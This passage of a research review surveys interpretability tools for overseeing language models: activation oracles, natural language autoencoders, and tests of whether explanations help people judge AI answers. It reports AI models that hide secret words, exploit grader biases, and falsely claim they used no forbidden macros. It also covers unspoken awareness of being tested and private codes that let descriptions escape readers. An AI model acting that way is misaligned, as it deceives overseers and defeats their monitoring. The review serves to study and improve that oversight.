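| Llama-3.1-70B, map starting at random | 63.9 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Nearest neighbour | 58.5 | 38.9 | 18.5 |
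| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 40.1 | 43.3 | 21.0 |

The nearest-neighbour method finds the most similar feature in the training data and repeats its description. The copy did much better, so it had learned more than a list of examples. Qwen3-8B came fairly close to the copy on unseen features, but on full activations it got less than half the copy's score. It also did worse on full activations than a Llama model that had not been trained as an explainer, although the researchers gave the Llama model an advantage by taking the best of its five attempts.

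Some of the reference descriptions used to score the explainers are wrong. Li and Guo's team examined 100 descriptions that GPT-4.1-mini had given a score of 0, and found that only about 27% were clear errors by the explainer. Poor reference descriptions were the most common problem. For example, the database described one feature as relating to computational processes, but the feature activated strongly on phrases such as "rather than". The explainer correctly described it as marking comparisons or contrasts. The scores on unseen features therefore probably understate the explainers' accuracy. But even with a perfect description, an overseer would know only what a feature responds to, not whether it affected a particular decision.

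The copy also learned from far fewer examples than Qwen3-8B, which matters because labelling features is expensive. With 0.8% of the training data, it reached 71% to 89% of its final scores, depending on the measure, compared with 24% to 66% for Qwen3-8B. It performed about as well with that 0.8% as the nearest-neighbour method did with all the data.

### Testing the privileged access hypothesis

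Li and Guo's team propose that models trained to explain their own internal computations "can do so more accurately than ...", which they call the privileged access hypothesis. Barez and colleagues, in their survey of methods for studying models' internals, give a more ambitious version, in which a model interpreting itself can also access information that outsiders could not reliably recover from its behaviour.

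The other two tasks support the narrower version. The table shows how often each explainer's prediction was entirely correct:

| Task and target | Copy of the target | Other model | Copy, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching, Qwen3-8B | 64.0% | 54.1% | 5.0% |
| Patching, Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6% | 41.7% | 3.2% |
| Removing a hint, Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 58.1% | 8.9% |
| Removing a hint, Llama-3.1-8B | 63.8% | 56.7% | 8.1% |

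The other model was Llama when the target was Qwen, and vice versa. The copy did better in every row, so the result can't be due to Llama or Qwen being the better explainer overall.

But sibling models do about as well as a copy. Llama-3-8B is a separate model with the same architecture and similar training, and its scores for explaining Llama-3.1-8B are almost identical to the copy's. When the target was Gemma-2-9B, the version of Gemma trained to follow instructions scored 57.1 on unseen features, compared with 43.5 for a copy of the target and 34.5 for Llama-3.1-8B. The strict hypothesis is false in this case, but the results fit a looser claim, that a model and its close relatives best explain its features.

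Results from the 70-billion-weight Llama show why relatives of the target might do well. This model is more capable than the target, but its activations are arranged differently, so it needs a map from the target's activations to its own. When the map started at random, the large model scored 63.9 on unseen features and 12.6 on full activations. The scores rose to 74.1 and 33.8 when the researchers fitted the map in advance, so that it turned the target's activation for a piece of text into something close to the large model's own activation for the same text. They did not fit such a map for Qwen3-8B, so nobody knows how much doing so would reduce its deficit.

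Alignment can't explain the results for hints, because the explainers received only text. A copy of the target has another advantage there: it shares the target's knowledge and mistakes, so it can predict how the target would answer without the hint by answering the question itself.

For the patching task, Li, Guo and colleagues also trained copies that never saw the copied activation. Without it, Qwen3-8B's score fell only from 64.0% to 59.9%, which was still higher than the 54.1% that Llama scored with it. Most of the Qwen copy's success on this task therefore probably came from the text and the location of the patch.

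### Similarity or introspection

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) argues that this kind of advantage comes from architecture and is not evidence of introspection, because a model's layers already work with its own activations, whereas another model must first learn to translate them.

Under one definition, a model's report must meet two conditions to count as introspection. It must depend on internal states in a way that nobody could work out from the input alone. It must also come from an internal state that represents something about another internal state, such as "my answer was a guess". Accuracy doesn't show that a report meets the second condition. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an activation exceeds a certain size. The rule might detect tampering reliably, but it would not be introspective because it only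 compares an activation with a threshold.

Jack Lindsey at Anthropic had added the pattern for a concept to Claude models' activations, and the models sometimes reported that someone had injected a thought. Singh and colleagues repeated this with open-weight models and added a condition in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with the concept but left its activations unchanged. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B frequently reported an injected thought in this condition too. Even when the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a separate option, the models could not tell the two cases apart. The models may have noticed only that something was unusual. None had been trained for this task, so the experiment doesn't show what training could achieve.

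A defender of self-explanation can reply that the privileged access hypothesis is about accuracy. An overseer checking whether a hint changed an answer has little reason to care whether the explainer introspected or worked out its own answer to the question.

A 2025 study by Dillon Plunkett and others provides better evidence for the first condition than the feature experiments do. Singh and colleagues describe it as the most carefully controlled positive result. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o to choose between things such as condos or refrigerators on behalf of imaginary people. Each person had random preferences, which the training data never stated. The researchers then asked the model how much weight it gave to each attribute, and its reports correlated at 0.54 with the weights behind its choices. Further training on accurate reports raised this to 0.74 for kinds of choice that the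 training had not covered. A model without the first round of training could not guess the weights, so common sense about what people want does not explain the result. The model may still have been recalling a fact about itself stored during training rather than observing a decision as it made it.

Other findings are evidence against privileged access. In the previous section's work on editing prompts, a second model trained on the same data predicted the first model's behaviour as well as the first model did. Barez and colleagues also cite an experiment in which models estimated their own sampling temperature, a setting for how random their outputs are, no better than they estimated other models'. They conclude that privileged access is possible on some tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable.

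If a model's similarity to another makes it good at explaining that model's computations, an overseer who distrusts a model doesn't have to rely on a copy of it for explanations. A similar model that the overseer trusts might explain it equally well.

### Asking free questions about activations

The explainers above answer questions of a fixed form, but overseers would often prefer to ask whatever they like. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained explainers in *Activation Oracles* to answer open-ended questions about a target model's activations in ordinary language.

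An activation oracle starts as a copy of the target with a small set of extra trainable weights. Its prompt contains a layer number, a row of question marks as placeholders and a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add one of the target's activations at each placeholder. If h is the oracle's own activation there and v is the target's, the new activation is

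h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖,

where ‖ ‖ means the length of the list as a vector. This scales v to the same size as h, so activations from different sources have a similar effect.

The training data consisted of about a million examples of three types. In one, the oracle answered questions about the instructions the target had received. In another, it answered yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a statement was true. In the most common type, it predicted up to 20 tokens (words or parts of words) that came before or after the activations. Anyone can produce unlimited examples of that type from ordinary text. Training an oracle for Qwen3-8B took only ten hours on one high-end graphics processor.

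Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. Twenty versions of Gemma-2-9B gave hints about a secret word, such as "moon", but never said it. The word was in the models' weights, not in the prompt. When asked for the word, the oracle was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that examined a model's internals. In another test, a version of Llama-3.3-70B followed coded instructions without revealing them. The oracle identified the instructions 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method of that kind.

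Simpler methods were still competitive. On one of the three secret-keeping tests, the best method that used only the model's text did better than the oracle. That method had the model continue a message beginning "The secret is".

The oracles could also help detect what fine-tuning had changed. The researchers trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports, mixed with ordinary conversations. They then gave the oracle the difference between the original and fine-tuned models' activations on a harmless prompt. An AI agent that used the oracle's answers scored 2 out of 5 on average, a score given for naming the subject of the training without recognising that the model was misaligned. An existing method scored the same, but researchers had to tune it separately for each task.

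Karvonen and colleagues report that the oracles often guess wrong and give an answer even when they have little information, because their training did not teach them to express uncertainty.

### Passing the test without looking inside

Suppose a target reads a sentence about the United States, and an explainer receives the target's activations and has to name the country's currency. If the explainer answers "the dollar", it may have found the target's knowledge of currencies in the activations, or it may have recovered only the words "United States" and supplied the currency from its own knowledge.

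Millicent Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, checked this by giving a model the original text and the question, without any activations. The questions covered six types of fact from earlier evaluations of explainers. For Llama-3.1-8B, a trained explainer and the text-only model were both right 64% of the time. For Ministral-8B, the explainer scored 61% and the text-only model 68%. The researchers also trained a model to reconstruct the input text from the activations, and answers based on the reconstruction matched the explainer's accuracy on most types of fact. A high score on this benchmark is therefore no evidence that an explainer has learned anything about the target beyond the text the target read.

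The researchers then invented people with favourite foods, sports and so on, and trained the target, but not the explainer, on their biographies. When the facts fitted what a name suggests, the explainer gave the right country of origin 72% of the time, compared with 36% for a model that had only the text. When the researchers shuffled the facts between people, the explainer's score fell to 3%. When the names and facts were pure fantasy, it scored 0% on every question.

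They also tried the reverse, with an explainer that had learned about the invented people and a target that had not. The explainer should have found nothing about these people in the target's activations, but it gave the answer it had learned itself between 12% and 45% of the time, depending on the question. Lucky guesses may explain part of this, since the invented facts had few possible values, but an overseer would have concluded that the target knew things it had never learned.

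Karvonen and colleagues repeated the test with shuffled facts. Their oracles for open-weight models got about 14% right, compared with 5% for models with no training as explainers. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 got 35%. The larger training set seems to have taught the oracles to read some, but not most, of the facts that the text did not contain.

Another control keeps the words the same and changes the information given to the target model. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) gave Qwen3-32B two versions of each problem. For example, a problem about a swimming pool stated either the pool's length and width or only its area. They took activations from identical neutral phrases after both versions, such as "No, because it's a", and asked the oracle whether the model was missing information. The oracle gave the same yes-or-no answer for both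 versions in 53 of 54 cases, and it never identified what was missing. In other tests, nearly half of its answers were too vague to be wrong, and some specific ones were plainly invented. When the model was arranging plates around a table, the oracle described it as rearranging the letters of "BANANA".

The table collects the ways an explainer can succeed without reading the target's computation, along with a control for each:

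| What could produce the right answer | Control |
|---|---|
| The words of the input | Give a similar model the text without the activations |
| The explainer's own knowledge | Ask about facts that only the target has learned, and also about facts that only the explainer has learned |
| Words close to the activations | Keep those words and change the text before them |
| The explainer's ability to answer as the target would | Train a copy that never sees the activations |

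Even with these controls, comparing another model with a copy of the target is fair only if researchers also align the other model's activations with the target's before training.

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, argue that some of the poor results came from how researchers measured success. The original oracle was right only half the time on a yes-or-no test for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), because it nearly always answered "No". But it tended to give "Yes" a higher probability in the sycophantic cases. When one sycophantic case was paired with one non-sycophantic case, these probabilities ranked them correctly 83% of the time. This is a partial rebuttal at best, because the oracle scored no more than 60% on the same ranking measure in Jakkli and colleagues' sycophancy test, where chance is 50%.

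Bauer and colleagues also improved the training by having a language model split the target's reasoning traces in two and write questions about the second part that would be hard to answer from the words of the first. Together with other changes, this raised the oracle's score on their new set of tests from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. Asking the same question ten times also helps. In the secret-word test, single answers were right 47% of the time, but answers given in at least eight of the ten attempts were right 94% of the time. Only 19% of the items had an answer that consistent. The improved oracles still frequently invent things, and Bauer and colleagues expect natural language autoencoders, which learn to describe activations by rebuilding them from the description, to be a better starting point.

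An overseer can also read a model's transcripts, which takes fewer resources than reading its activations. According to Barez and colleagues, a 2026 experiment found that AI agents given only the transcripts predicted how a model would behave in altered situations as well as agents that also had tools for reading activations, including oracles.

### Blind spots that a copy inherits

In most tests of activation oracles, researchers train two copies of an ordinary model, one to serve as the oracle and the other to misbehave. The oracle therefore starts without the fault it has to find. An overseer with a newly developed model may have no copy without the fault to train an oracle from.

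Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues tested oracles that started from a faulty model. They used small models with harmless quirks, either a preference for Italian food or a fixation on submarines. An oracle that started from a model with the food preference usually missed that preference in other models, but it detected the submarine fixation about as well as an oracle that started from a normal model. The reverse was true of an oracle that started from a model with the submarine fixation. An oracle that started from one of the secret-word models was also much worse at finding that model's word.

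Fornasiere and colleagues' suggested explanation is that the oracle learns to ignore a tendency that the model always has. If a model is always inclined towards Italian food, every activation that the oracle sees during training contains some trace of this, but no correct answer in the training data depends on it. The experiments used models that expressed their quirks fully, and a weaker or more gradual fault might have a smaller effect.

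Using an earlier version of the model as the explainer would avoid the problem if the fault came from a known stage of fine-tuning. But some behaviours emerge during pre-training, and in those cases no earlier version is both free of the fault and similar enough to the current model to read its activations well.

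## Scoring explanations by rebuilding the internal state from them

Researchers train activation oracles on questions whose answers they already know, such as what instructions the target model received. Nobody knows everything an activation contains, so a general description of one can't be checked against a known answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, Anthropic, May 2026) instead scores a description by how well the activation can be rebuilt from it. One model describes an activation in words, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The closer the rebuilt activation is to the original, the higher the reward.

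A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is therefore a separate explainer whose Info score doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the explanation, including how convincing it sounds. However, a true explanation may not score higher than a false one.

### From activation to text and back

The researchers make three copies of the target model. One stays unchanged and supplies the activations. The second, called the verbaliser, receives an activation in place of one word of its prompt and writes a description of it. The third, called the reconstructor, reads the description and outputs a list of numbers of the same length as the activation. If h is the original activation, z is the description and AR(z) is the reconstruction, training reduces the loss

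L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²,

which is the squared distance between the original and the reconstruction, averaged over many activations and descriptions. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, with h as the correct answer. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, which makes descriptions with small errors more likely.

The fraction of variance explained (FVE) compares this loss with the error from always guessing the average activation, h̄:

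FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²).

For example, if guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstructions give 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. A perfect reconstruction has an FVE of 1.

A fresh copy of the model writes nonsense when it is given an activation in place of a word, so the researchers begin with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads a piece of text and lists the features that a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of it. The verbaliser then learns to write such lists from activations, and the reconstructor learns to turn the lists back into activations. The warm start usually gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Training on the loss then raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models.

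The method takes a lot of compute. Training an NLA for Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors, not counting the warm start. The verbaliser also writes about 500 tokens for each activation. For transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens, describing every activation becomes impractical, and an overseer has to choose which ones to describe.

### Why false text can earn a high score

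The loss doesn't require the description to be true or even readable. Suppose the verbaliser wrote "mouse" for rabbits and "rabbit" for mice, and the reconstructor swapped the words back before rebuilding the activation. The loss would stay the same, but a person reading the description would get the animal wrong.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proved this in general. Let σ be any rule that exchanges texts one for one, and let σ⁻¹ be the rule that reverses it. If the verbaliser applies σ to its text and the reconstructor applies σ⁻¹ before reading it, the reconstruction is

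AR(σ⁻¹(σ(z))) = AR(z),

so every reconstruction score is unchanged. No score, however high, can guarantee that a reader who takes the text literally will learn the truth.

The warm start teaches the verbaliser to write ordinary English, and a penalty discourages it from straying too far from that style. In early runs without a warm start, some descriptions turned into garbled text while the FVE went up. To look for hidden codes in the finished NLAs, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reworded the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so the reconstructor was mostly using the meaning of the text. The researchers think enough further training would probably produce a code.

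A description in plain English can still be wrong about what an activation does. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, imagine a description that links an activation to apologetic words such as "sorry" and adds that the model has decided to break bad news gently. The first half may be enough for the reconstructor to identify the activation. If so, the second half could be missing or false without affecting the score. If the second half improves the score, it does so because its wording moves the reconstruction closer to the original, and a false statement could do the same.

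The warm start is another possible source of error. Claude writes the lists for it from the text alone, so the verbaliser first learns to reproduce an outsider's guesses about the model. This resembles ARC's human simulator, although the later training does not reward agreement with those guesses.

### Editing the plan for a rhyme

The best evidence that the descriptions contain real information comes from cases where researchers checked them by another method. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Descriptions of its activation at the line break suggested that the model already planned to end the next line with "rabbit".

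The researchers edited one of these descriptions, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They then rebuilt an activation from each version and added the difference between the two to Opus's activation at the line break. When the addition was large enough, Opus stopped ending the line with "rabbit". About half the time the edit worked as intended, producing a line such as "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". Other attempts gave odd results, including "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

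This shows that the edited content can influence what the model writes, but adding something derived from the word "mouse" might simply make "mouse" more likely. In a second experiment, which addressed this objection, Opus had to give an odd number while its system prompt contained code that rewarded even ones. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the descriptions and applied the difference in the same way. Opus then gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change of the same kind, although the edit did not introduce the word "odd".

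Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captured Opus's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld accept that the activation affected the choice, but point out that the activation might represent the instructions rather than a belief. The result also depended on small details of the prompt and could not be reproduced through Anthropic's public service.

### Finding causes that the transcript does not show

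An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in another language, such as Russian or Arabic. In one case, the user mentioned vodka, but the descriptions referred to Russian before that point, and Opus still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". Across five such transcripts, the descriptions mentioned the language of the eventual answer long before Opus used it, and rarely mentioned other foreign languages.

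The researchers suspected that some training examples combined a question translated into English with an answer left in its original language, and they later found such examples. This is strong evidence because the training data exist independently of the NLA, and because nobody had to suspect Russian in advance, whereas someone would have to suspect it before asking an activation oracle about it.

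In another case, a user asked Opus to solve an arithmetic problem with a calculation tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had relied on an answer it worked out beforehand. A separate method that traces the influence of individual features supported this account.

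Descriptions can also reveal a possible motive. Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, used a macro in a task that forbade macros and added a line of code stating that it had used none. The model did not explain the line in its written output, but the descriptions referred to misleading a grader. An overseer might have found the macro by reading the code, but could not have told from the code alone whether the false statement was deliberate.

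### Unspoken awareness of being tested

Safety tests are less informative if a model behaves well only because it recognises them. To check whether Opus 4.6 recognised tests, the researchers took activations from 50 random points in each of its responses and generated a description of each activation. A judge model flagged a response if any of its 50 descriptions indicated that Opus thought it was being tested.

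Anthropic reports that descriptions indicated awareness of being tested 16% of the time in a test of destructive behaviour while coding, although Opus never mentioned it. The rate was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and below 1% in ordinary conversations with users. The rate fell or stayed the same when the researchers made the tests more realistic. As expected, it rose when they added activations associated with being tested to Opus's own and fell when they subtracted them.

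These results show that the measure responds to something related to testing. Šekrst and Geld object that an activation representing an artificial-looking prompt would produce the same result, even if the model had no belief about being tested. The percentages also depend on flagging a response if any of the 50 descriptions qualified. In a test involving blackmail, the measure found less awareness than Opus stated openly, apparently because the 50 points usually missed the short passage where Opus stated it.

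Asking the target model directly would take less effort, but the model might lie, or might realise it was being tested only once someone asked. The verbaliser sees one activation instead of the whole conversation, and its reward depends on how well that activation can be rebuilt from its explanation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore suggest that the verbaliser may describe an activation honestly even if the target model would not.

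### Auditing a model with a planted motive

The researchers tested whether NLAs can help uncover a hidden motive in a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that others had deliberately misaligned. Its training data included documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 supposed biases of the models that score AI systems in training. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so. For instance, it added chocolate to recipes because the study claimed that these models rate recipes with chocolate higher.

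AI agents investigated the model, and succeeded if they found that it had learned about these biases and was exploiting them. Without access to the training data, agents succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with NLAs and less than 3% of the time without them, even when they had other tools for examining activations.

The improvement is large in relative terms, but the agents still failed at least 85% of the time. The researchers also trained the NLA on a layer where earlier work had located a relevant feature. An auditor of a new model would not know which layer to choose, and NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not the idea that connected them. NLAs gave no benefit when agents could search the part of the training data that contained the invented study, because a simple search found the study almost immediately.

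The NLA in this test started from the misaligned model. Activation oracles that start from a faulty model often miss its fault, so even occasional success is encouraging.

### Invented details

NLA descriptions often contain false statements about the text that the model was reading. One description from the couplet experiment quoted a line about wearing a white jacket that wasn't in the prompt. Such confabulations usually fit the text's general subject. For a passage on Korean history, the verbaliser might name a real historical source that the passage didn't mention.

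Zhang and Turner (2026) quote accuracy figures for Opus 4.6 in *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders*. They report that 64% of claims about a text's theme were true, compared with 28% of claims about named people or things and 24% of claims about details. Training on the loss did not noticeably reduce the rate of false claims in Anthropic's natural language autoencoders.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read descriptions for their themes and give more weight to claims that recur across neighbouring words, which are more often true. They check claims about the text against the text itself, and use other methods to confirm claims about the model's reasoning before relying on them. When they deleted individual claims from descriptions, removing true claims raised the reconstruction error more on average than removing false ones. The difference was too inconsistent to show whether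 a particular claim was true.

These precautions work best for ordinary behaviour. Šekrst and Geld argue that they are least available for hidden goals and deliberate deception, where researchers know the truth only if they planted it in a test model. The accuracy figures also cover only claims about the text, so claims about the model's reasoning could be wrong more or less often.

Zhang and Turner tested how much accuracy depends on the warm start. They trained two NLAs for the small model Qwen2.5-7B, one with Claude's usual lists and one with lists that Claude had filled with false statements. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged which of the NLAs' claims were true of the text.

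| | Usual lists | False lists |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE at the end | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| True claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| True claims at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs had almost equal final FVEs, although one made about ten times as many true claims as the other. With the usual lists, training on the loss made the descriptions less accurate. The NLA for Opus 4.6 was much more accurate than either, despite a lower FVE of 0.61, so a larger model or more training data may improve accuracy in ways that FVE does not measure.

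The reconstructor may need only a little true information to rebuild the internal state. Claude nearly always quoted the last words of the text correctly, even when told to make every statement false. An NLA that described only the end of the text reached an FVE of 0.67.

Training did remove statements that didn't help reconstruction. When Zhang and Turner added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every list, the verbaliser dropped the sentence within the first eighth of the reinforcement learning.

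### How little the score depends on specific claims

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, July 2026) measures how much a reconstruction depends on each claim in a description. If the description mentions a city, for example, a judge model changes only the city, and the reconstructor rebuilds the activation from the edited description. If the score falls by more than a set threshold, the claim counts as grounded.

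The score is the similarity between the rebuilt activation and the original, scaled so that unrelated activations score 0 and a perfect match scores 1. It is not directly comparable with FVE. The released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.84, but only about 2% of its 1,517 specific claims were grounded (1.6% to 4.2%, depending on the threshold). Rewording a description lowered the score only to 0.75, while masking its content words lowered it to 0.04. The reconstructor therefore used the general subject and very few of the details.

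The 2% figure is a lower bound because the test misses some claims that do match the activation. A related test detected only 28% of the topics that activations were known to contain. A small change in the score may also be hard to detect when the rest of the description already identifies the subject.

Many of the details were probably never in the activation. Probes trained to read specific facts from a single activation recovered about 6% of them, after correcting for chance, and did about three times as well on the general subject. The verbaliser has to write a full description anyway, so it fills the gaps with likely details.

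### Words that only the two models understand

Dingeto also found a case in which the activation did contain the facts but the verbaliser described them falsely. The experiment used short artificial stories with a known character, place, object, activity and ending. Dingeto took each activation after the story had mentioned the object but before it reached the activity. In one example, Mia was in a forest with a compass, and later juggled and found a bead. The verbaliser got only her name right, but the description scored 0.94:

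| Word in the description | Truth | Fall in the score when changed |
|---|---|---|
| Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| market | forest | 0.10 |
| mirror | compass | 0.11 |
| paint | juggle | 0.14 |
| shell | bead | 0.00 |

The reconstruction depended on three false words and hardly at all on the one true word. "Paint" cannot have described the activity, because the model had not reached that part of the story. Training had apparently made "paint" a signal for something else between the verbaliser and the reconstructor. Dingeto calls this a private code, and found such codes in all five runs of ordinary NLA training.

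A reconstructor trained separately from the verbaliser had not learned the codes. With it, the share of coded words that counted as grounded fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims stayed grounded. Rewording a description might not expose such a code, because if "market" stands for "forest", "bazaar" might too. Anthropic's tests with reworded descriptions therefore do not rule out codes based on meaning.

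The evidence from NLAs for real language models is mixed. Denamganaï compared how well the reconstructors of two released NLAs could use each other's descriptions to recognise true statements about a conversation. Qwen's reconstructor had no advantage with Qwen's descriptions. Gemma's reconstructor had an advantage with Gemma's descriptions, which suggests a private convention, but the advantage reversed when Denamganaï reworded the true statements.

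### Training the target model to stay readable

Dingeto first tried to repair NLAs by rewarding the verbaliser for grounded claims. The reward went up because the verbaliser rearranged its sentences, but the independent audit found no improvement. Training the target model to make its activations more like their reconstructions also failed, because it erased information that probes could previously read.

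The method that worked, called RECAP, trains the target model to keep chosen facts easy to read. During training, small linear readers (each computes weighted sums of an activation's numbers) try to recover those facts from the target's activations. The target and the readers together minimise

prediction error + w × reading error,

where the prediction error measures how well the target predicts text, and w sets how much readability counts. The correct answers come from outside the model, so erasing a fact can't reduce the reading error. The readers also work directly on the activation, with no text in between where a code could form.

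On the artificial stories, newly trained probes could read the chosen facts perfectly. New NLAs stated nearly all of them correctly and developed no private codes in five runs, but prediction error rose by 0.001 nats, a standard unit for such errors.

Dingeto then trained Pythia-160M, a very small language model, further on ordinary text. The chosen facts were whether each of 64 common words had appeared recently. The ranking score in the table is the chance that a probe rates a true claim above a false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

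| Result on Pythia-160M | Ordinary training | RECAP |
|---|---|---|
| Words in the descriptions that had really occurred | 6% | 44% |
| Ranking score for the descriptions' claims | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| Ranking score after edits designed to deceive | 0.51 | 0.95 |

For the last row, Dingeto replaced true words in the descriptions with whichever false word gave the best reconstruction score. This removed about 87% of the penalty that a random false word would have caused, so the score was almost useless for detecting the false words. A probe on the RECAP model still detected most of them because the edits changed the text but not the activation.

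More than half of the words stated in descriptions from the RECAP model's NLA were still false, even though the same facts could be recovered well with the probe. A larger reconstructor and direct rewards for truth did not close this gap. For the chosen facts, an overseer would do better to rely on the probe than on the descriptions.

The RECAP model was also no easier to check than the ordinary one for words that Dingeto had not chosen in advance. Keeping 64 words readable raised the prediction error by 0.010 nats, too little to distinguish from zero, but keeping 512 readable raised it by 0.14 to 0.20. Most of the gain in readability disappeared within 250 steps of further training without the readers, so developers would have to keep using the readers. RECAP also shows only that the model stores a fact. Altering the relevant activations barely changed the model's behaviour, so it may not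 have been using the stored facts.

An overseer can check whether a word has occurred by searching the text. But to make a model's knowledge of plagiarism readable, developers would need training examples labelled as copied or original, and the overseer lacks those labels. Developers could create some labelled examples by planting copies, but the result might not extend to copying they had not planted.

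### Telling a true account from a false one

The audits above test the reconstruction score, but an overseer needs to know whether reading the descriptions leads to correct judgements. Denamganaï tested this on 96 conversations with Qwen2.5-7B and 93 with Gemma-3-12B. A model wrote a short, true statement about each conversation and up to eight false versions with one or two details changed. A judge model then read an NLA description of a single activation near the end of the conversation and tried to pick the true statement.

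The score measures how much better the judge did than when it was given a description of an unrelated conversation, as a share of the largest possible improvement. The judge scored 12% with Qwen's descriptions, about 25% with Gemma's, and between 92% and 100% with the transcript. Most readers could tell from the descriptions which conversation a statement came from, but they did much worse at telling which details were true.

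A transcript is the best possible evidence for such facts, so the comparison does not test the main purpose of an NLA. Denamganaï also tested whether a hint had caused an answer. In some cases the hint pointed to a wrong answer that the model then adopted, and in others the same hint pointed to the answer the model would have given anyway, so the two transcripts looked alike. A probe could find information about the hint's influence in the activation, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint, and the readers that used them scored no higher than 8%.

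A test on one activation cannot reproduce how Anthropic's researchers use NLAs, which is to read many descriptions from each transcript and look for recurring themes. Both models are also much smaller than Opus 4.6. But the probe's success shows that the relevant information was in the activation and that the verbaliser left it out. The reconstruction reward does not favour the facts an overseer most needs, because those facts may occupy only a small part of the activation and so contribute little to the total error.

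### Later attempts to make descriptions more useful

One response is to describe only what has changed between two versions of a model. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) subtracts an original model's activations from those of a version trained to conceal a secret word. NLA descriptions of the difference revealed the word for most of the models tested. Training the NLA on such differences improved the results further, including for models left out of that training. The method requires an earlier version of the model without the secret.

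*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (November 2026) changes the training by combining activations from several layers and positions, averaging activations so that long transcripts take less compute to cover, and adding supervision for factual accuracy to reduce unsupported claims. Its tests are closer to an auditor's work than reconstruction is. One checks whether a misleading hint caused an error, and another checks whether the model internally represents that it has made something up.

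Šekrst and Geld propose testing individual claims about what an activation does. A researcher would edit the claim and rebuild the activation, as in the experiment with the rhyme. If the reconstruction doesn't change, the score is no evidence for the claim. If it does change, the researcher can add the difference to the target's activation and see whether the model behaves as the claim predicts. They would label every claim a hypothesis until it passes such a test. The test can refute a claim, but may not distinguish between explanations that predict the same behaviour, such as a model's belief that it is being tested and its reaction to an artificial-looking prompt.

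## Whether explanations help people judge AI decisions

Most of the training methods described so far use a program, a judge model or another network to score the explanation. But a human overseer has to be able to read the explanation and use it to judge the AI's work better than they would have without it. This requirement is separate from faithfulness, because a faithful explanation may be too long or technical to help, and an unfaithful one may still contain an argument that exposes an error.

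### Detecting errors, trusting more and working harder

An explanation can help a reader notice that an answer is wrong, but it can also make the reader more willing to accept the answer, whether or not it is right. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* defines over-reliance as accepting or following incorrect AI recommendations. An explanation that only increases trust makes over-reliance more common. Explanations also take time to read, whether or not they help.

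Approval ratings can't distinguish better detection from greater trust. Suppose a model gives 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones, and people decide which to accept:

| What people read | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Approval rate | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 60 | 50 | 55% | 55% |
| An informative explanation | 80 | 30 | 55% | 75% |
| A persuasive explanation | 80 | 70 | 75% | 55% |

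The informative explanation greatly improves people's judgement but does not change the approval rate. The persuasive one raises approval by 20 points but does not improve their judgement. If developers reward explanations by approval, training favours the persuasive one. To see the difference, researchers need to know which answers are right and count separately how often people accept right answers and wrong ones.

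### What happened when people read explanations

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports an experiment with 125 high school graduates. Each person judged whether eight answers by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 were correct, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. The problems came from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam, and four of the answers were wrong. Most people could not solve the problems themselves, so they had to rely on whatever came with the answer.

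| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| R1's reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| A summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
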